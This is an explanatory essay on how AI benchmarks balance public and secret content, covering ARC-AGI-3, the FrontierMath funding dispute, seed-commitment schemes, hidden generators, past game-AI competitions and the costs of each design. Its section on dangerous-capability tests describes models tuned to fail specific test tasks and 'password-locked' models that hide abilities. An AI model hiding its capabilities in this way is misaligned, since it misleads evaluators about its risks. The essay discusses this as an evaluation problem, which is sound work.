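The ARC Prize Foundation keeps most of its games private and doesn't release their informal names, since a name could hint at the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the official leaderboard will never include scores on the 25 public games, because the Foundation can't make sure developers haven't used them in their work.

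### What secrecy costs

Some people always know the contents of a secret test. METR required someone other than the author to work through each task before submission, so at least two people outside METR knew it. Members of the public played ARC-AGI-3's hidden games during testing, and a few partners have the most closely guarded set.

Testing a commercial model also means sending the tasks to the company that runs it. Chollet and colleagues warn that the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have passed through commercial interfaces and could leak. In interactive games, better models expose more of the test, because the company's servers receive only the levels its model reaches. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, so OpenAI's servers must have received almost all of those levels and moves that win them. Outsiders can't see whether a company keeps such records or trains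 on them.

Outsiders also can't check the tasks themselves. In May 2026, when the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was already a year and a half old, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch corrected the benchmark in June. Only 12 of the 338 problems in the corrected version are public, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so hardly any outsiders could have found the errors. Epoch made the corrections without outside pressure, but users of a secret test have to rely on its owner to do that.

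### The dispute over FrontierMath

FrontierMath is also an example of a test that one developer, OpenAI, could see and its competitors couldn't. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported that an Epoch contractor then complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized.

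Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

Besiroglu responded to the complaint in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* by pointing to two safeguards: a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen. Neither gave outsiders much assurance. They couldn't verify the verbal agreement, and a developer that agrees not to train on problems can still use them to choose between versions of a model. Epoch was still finalizing the holdout set after o3's presentation, and it planned to give OpenAI those 50 problems without the solutions.

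An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used the data to guide o3's development at all, and no evidence has emerged that it did. But readers had to rely on OpenAI's word to interpret the 25% score, and an independent benchmark is supposed to make that unnecessary.

A later holdout set made a rough check possible. FrontierMath's hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 48 private problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of them, along with their solutions, while Epoch held out the other 20. In two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, and five of those were held out. The model solved 11% of the problems OpenAI had and 25% of the held-out ones, the opposite of what a leak would produce.

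With so few problems, the 95% range for the difference is wide, from about 36 points lower to about 8 points higher on the problems OpenAI had. If the two groups are equally hard, the result is evidence against a large benefit from access, but a small one is still possible. In one of the two runs, Epoch entered the problems by hand in the companies' web apps, so OpenAI's servers also received the held-out problems, but not the solutions.

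### Seeds that nobody knows in advance

The simplest way to keep a public generator's instances secret is to draw the seeds after the developer has finished the model. For the key-and-door rooms, this would work as follows:

1. The developer submits an agent, and the evaluator stores a copy.
2. The evaluator draws 100 seeds at random and generates the rooms.
3. The agent plays them.
4. The evaluator publishes the seeds together with the score.

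The agent can't have memorized the test rooms, and anyone can rerun the test afterwards. But the developer can still have the agent practise on millions of similar rooms. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the evaluator has no copy of it to store and must trust the developer not to change the agent during the test.

Everyone else has to trust the evaluator, who could draw several sets of seeds and report only the result they like best. If an agent solves half of all rooms, its score on 100 rooms has a standard error of 5 points, and the best of ten such scores would average about 58%.

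An evaluator can rule out this kind of selection by committing to a secret seed before the test. The evaluator can use SHA-256, the function behind Agentick's seeds, because it is practically impossible to find two texts that give the same number. The procedure has four steps:

1. The evaluator picks a long random master seed, from which the program will derive the seeds of all the rooms.
2. The evaluator publishes the SHA-256 value of the master seed, the version of the generator and the number of rooms.
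3. The agents take the test.
4. The evaluator reveals the master seed. Anyone can check that it gives the published value, then regenerate the rooms and regrade the moves.

The master seed has to be long because anyone can find a short one by trying every possibility. A laptop could compute the SHA-256 values of all million six-digit seeds in about a second. The evaluator can test several models on the same rooms before revealing the seed, but needs a new seed after that.

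A dishonest evaluator could still try many master seeds before committing to one, or give the seed to a favoured developer. Both tricks fail if the room seeds also depend on a public random number, such as the result of a lottery drawn after the developers have submitted their agents. The evaluator can't predict that number, and the master seed is useless without it. Developers can still prepare at the schema level, because the rules are public from the start.

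### Rules that nobody can practise

To prevent preparation for the rules, an evaluator has to hide some of them. They can write two generators with the same format and publish only one. For example, keys might open doors in the public generator, while the hidden one might require the agent to push blocks onto switches in the right order.

Suppose an older model, finished before either generator existed, scores 40% on the public generator and 30% on the hidden one. A new model scores 80% and 45%. The gap between the new model's two scores is 35 points, but 10 of those probably reflect the greater difficulty of the hidden generator. The new model scores 40 points higher than the older one on the public generator and 15 points higher on the hidden one, a transfer ratio of 15 / 40, or about 0.38. PARAMETR-Bench's private seeds can't provide this comparison because they come from the same generator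 as the public ones.

The hidden generator has the weaknesses of any secret test. Outsiders can't inspect it, and each test of a commercial model shows the developer more of the generator's output. Once the developer has seen a few dozen rooms with blocks and switches, it can write an imitation of the generator.

Evaluators can limit the damage by replacing the hidden content regularly and publishing what they retire. Outsiders can then check the old tasks for faults, though too late to affect the original scores. Replacement makes it harder to compare scores over time, so evaluators need to run some of the same agents on both old and new tasks.

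An evaluator can also use tasks with no known answer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a computer can check a proposed solution. A model can't have memorized the answers, because nobody has found them. But most models will score zero on these problems, so the scores can't show how those models differ.

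### ARC-AGI-3's public and private games

ARC-AGI-3 has a public format and hidden rules. The Foundation divided its games into three sets:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Showing people and developers the format |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing commercial models through their companies' interfaces |
| Fully private | 55 | Scoring entries in the official competition |

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark has more than four private games for every public one. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation says that ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. Chollet and colleagues give different figures, listing 400 public training puzzles, 120 semi-private and 120 fully private. That is 3.3 public puzzles for each fully private one, or 1.7 if the semi-private ones count as private.

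The Foundation reversed the balance because it believes that training on look-alike puzzles had also helped models with the private ones, which were too similar to the public set. It therefore gave the private games of ARC-AGI-3 a wider range of mechanics and little overlap with the public games.

This makes preparation harder, but it also makes the public games less useful to outsiders. A lower score on the private games doesn't prove that a developer overfitted to the public ones, because the private games are harder and any agent should do worse on them. Outsiders also have to take the Foundation's word that the public and private games share so few mechanics.

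If the semi-private games leaked, comparing a model's scores on them with its scores on the fully private games could reveal the leak. But running a commercial model on the fully private games would expose those too, so the Foundation can't easily make this comparison for the models most likely to have benefited.

### What competitors prepare for when the content is hidden

For decades, researchers have run competitions with public formats and new content. Entrants couldn't tune their programs to particular tasks, so they tuned them to whatever remained predictable.

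The organisers of the General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, were worried by contests built on a single game. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes how the entries to a car-racing competition got faster over the years but contained more and more engineering specific to that game. The new competition used many games, all written in a simple public language called VGDL. A game's description lists its objects, what happens when two of them collide, and how the game ends.

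Each year's private validation and test sets had ten games apiece. Entrants could see provisional rankings on the validation games, but only the test games counted. *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) explains that the organisers reused each round's test games as training games for the next round and wrote new test games.

The agents never saw the rules of a game, but in the main track they could simulate the result of a move before making it, and they had 40 milliseconds to decide. So entrants wrote programs for a wide range of games. In five of the eight single-player contests up to 2018, the winner was a hyper-heuristic, a program that decides which of several simpler agents should play. One such program, YOLOBOT, won four times. This strategy made sense because, as *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) notes, different agents were best at different games and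 none dominated.

Hidden content offers little protection if it resembles the public content. In a 2018 contest for learning agents, the organisers published two levels of each game and hid three. They ran a standard learning agent called DQN for comparison. In the first game, it scored 61.5 on a hidden level that was very similar to a public one, but −1 and 0.3 on the other two hidden levels.

The International Planning Competition also has a public language, PDDL, but it gives planners the rules. A PDDL description specifies the possible actions and the goal, and the planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. New rules in PDDL therefore test planning but not exploration. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) describes how the organisers of the fourth competition looked for domains with different structures and based most of them on real applications.

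The competition has also separated prepared systems from unprepared ones. *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (2011) distinguishes planners with hand-coded knowledge from fully automated ones, and some domains were for only one group. ARC Prize makes a similar distinction with its community leaderboard, where developers can report their own results with special harnesses.

Domains from past planning competitions are public, and some have random generators. *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines* (2020) used these generators to create about 550 instances per domain for tuning domain descriptions to particular planners. Developers can also combine several planners in a portfolio, which runs them one after another, and use results on earlier problems to decide how much time each planner gets. *Novelty Heuristics, Multi-Queue Search, and Portfolios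 for Numeric Planning* (2024) gives each planner the same time instead, to reduce overfitting to the benchmarks.

The 2020 Procgen competition came closest to the design with two generators. Its 16 public games and four hidden ones all generated new levels. Teams submitted training code instead of finished agents, and the organisers removed any large files because they might have contained a trained network. They then ran the code on each game, including the hidden ones, for up to 8 million time steps. In the generalization track, they also allowed only 200 training levels per game and tested the resulting agents on 1,000 random levels.

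The teams could prepare their learning method, but not an agent for the hidden games. They adjusted the learning algorithm's settings, rescaled the rewards, and shifted or partly covered the images so that agents wouldn't depend on exact details. The winning team scored 0.61 in the generalization track, where 1 is about the best possible score. The organisers' own entry scored 0.20.

Mohanty and colleagues gave the hidden games half the total score in the first two rounds, but only a fifth in the final, where all 20 games counted equally. A method that gained 0.20 on every public game and nothing on the hidden ones would have raised its total by 0.10 in the second round and by 0.16 in the final. The final result was therefore less protected than the earlier results against methods that improved only on the public games.

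This design would be hard to use on today's largest models. Developers are unlikely to share their training code, and an evaluator couldn't afford to repeat the training.

### Rankings and tests for dangerous capabilities

How much an evaluator should publish also depends on which errors would do the most harm. In a ranking, inflated scores are the greater danger, especially if developers have prepared to different degrees. Practice may put the wrong model first if it raises only that model's score, whereas a 10-point rise for every model would leave the order unchanged. A ranking therefore benefits from hidden rules that no developer can practise.

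A test for dangerous capabilities has the opposite problem, because a score that is too low may lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The model has the skills to complete 60%, but it fails a quarter of those because it formats a command incorrectly. It scores 45%, so the developer doesn't have to add safeguards, although a user could fix the formatting in an afternoon.

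METR (2024) published guidance on eliciting a model's full abilities in such tests. The aim is to estimate what the model could do with a moderate amount of further work, since someone might steal and retrain it, and users will try many ways of prompting it. The evaluator first works on a development set, which is separate from the test tasks, and sorts the failures into three groups:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works for nearly all tasks. For example, the harness may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse for ethical reasons.
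- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.
- Trade-offs have a fix that helps with some tasks but may cause trouble in others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it uses up its budget.

The evaluator tries to correct all three kinds of failure on the development set, and stops when no major kind remains or when new ones keep appearing after the evaluator has fixed the top five. On the test set, the evaluator still repairs spurious failures, or counts those attempts as successes, but lets real failures stand. If the agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, the repairs may have been too specific to the development tasks.

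A known format helps safety evaluators a great deal, because developers can find and remove spurious failures before the test. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* goes further and recommends training the model on similar tasks as a bonus. ARC Prize would call that domain-specific overfitting. The two positions are compatible, because ARC Prize wants to know how a model handles something new, while a safety evaluator wants to know what a determined person could get it to do.

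METR recommends collecting specific evidence that a model memorized a solution before excluding a task on which it did well. An evaluator who is ranking models could reasonably exclude the task on weaker evidence, since a wrongly excluded task does less harm in a ranking.

But publishing the full schema of a danger test makes it easier for a developer to hide what a model can do. METR notes that a developer might adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. It therefore suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password, to see whether the evaluator can bring the ability out. The best compromise seems to be for evaluators to publish the format and a development set but keep the test tasks secret, so that developers can fix most spurious failures without learning exactly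 what to hide.

METR calls its recommendations informed guesses. When it published them, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three groups of failures are distinct. METR also warns in its overview of the method that an evaluator who mistakes real failures for spurious ones will overestimate the model's capabilities.

### What the designs cost

Secrecy is most expensive for hand-built tasks. METR originally paid three times what an expert would charge to do the task. For a task that takes ten hours at $100 an hour, that was $3,000, or $4,500 with a bonus for qualities such as being unlikely to be memorized. Replacing 100 such tasks would cost $300,000 to $450,000 each time.

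Language models can write tasks for far less than it costs to build them by hand. ClawEnvKit's environments cost about 8 cents each, and TASTE's customer-service tasks about $2.60. Once somebody has written a conventional generator, each additional task costs practically nothing.

Running an agent can cost much more than making the task. The winning entry in the 2025 ARC competition cost $0.20 per puzzle, while Claude Opus 4.5 with Poetiq's harness cost about $60, according to the company. A full ARC-AGI-3 test of a model at a high reasoning setting costs tens of thousands of dollars. At $20,000, each of the 55 semi-private games would cost about $360.

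These prices limit the main advantage of generators, which is that they can produce any number of fresh rooms. In the example above, detecting a gap of 2 points between two models took 6,272 rooms per model. If each room cost as much as a puzzle did for Gemini 3 Pro without a special harness ($0.81), that would come to about $5,000 per model. At the price with Poetiq's harness ($31), it would be about $194,000. An evaluator may only be able to afford a few hundred attempts.

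The last column of this table gives the cost of making a task unless it says otherwise:

| Purpose | Most harmful error | Suitable design | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing research methods | A result that nobody can repeat | Publish everything, and draw new seeds for the final comparison | Almost nothing with a conventional generator |
| Choosing an agent for a known job | A high score from memorized tasks | Publish the schema, and draw seeds after the agents are fixed | $0.08 to $2.60 if a language model writes the tasks |
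| Ranking models on unfamiliar tasks | Unequal preparation | Publish the format and some examples, hide the rules and replace the tasks regularly | $3,000 to $4,500 for ten hours of expert work; about $360 to run one ARC-AGI-3 game if a full test costs $20,000 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | A score that is too low | Publish the format and a development set, and keep the test tasks secret | $3,000 to $4,500 for ten hours of expert work, plus the work of removing spurious failures |
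| Measuring the effect of preparation | Mistaking practice for general ability | Publish one generator and keep a second one secret | Almost nothing per instance, once both generators exist |
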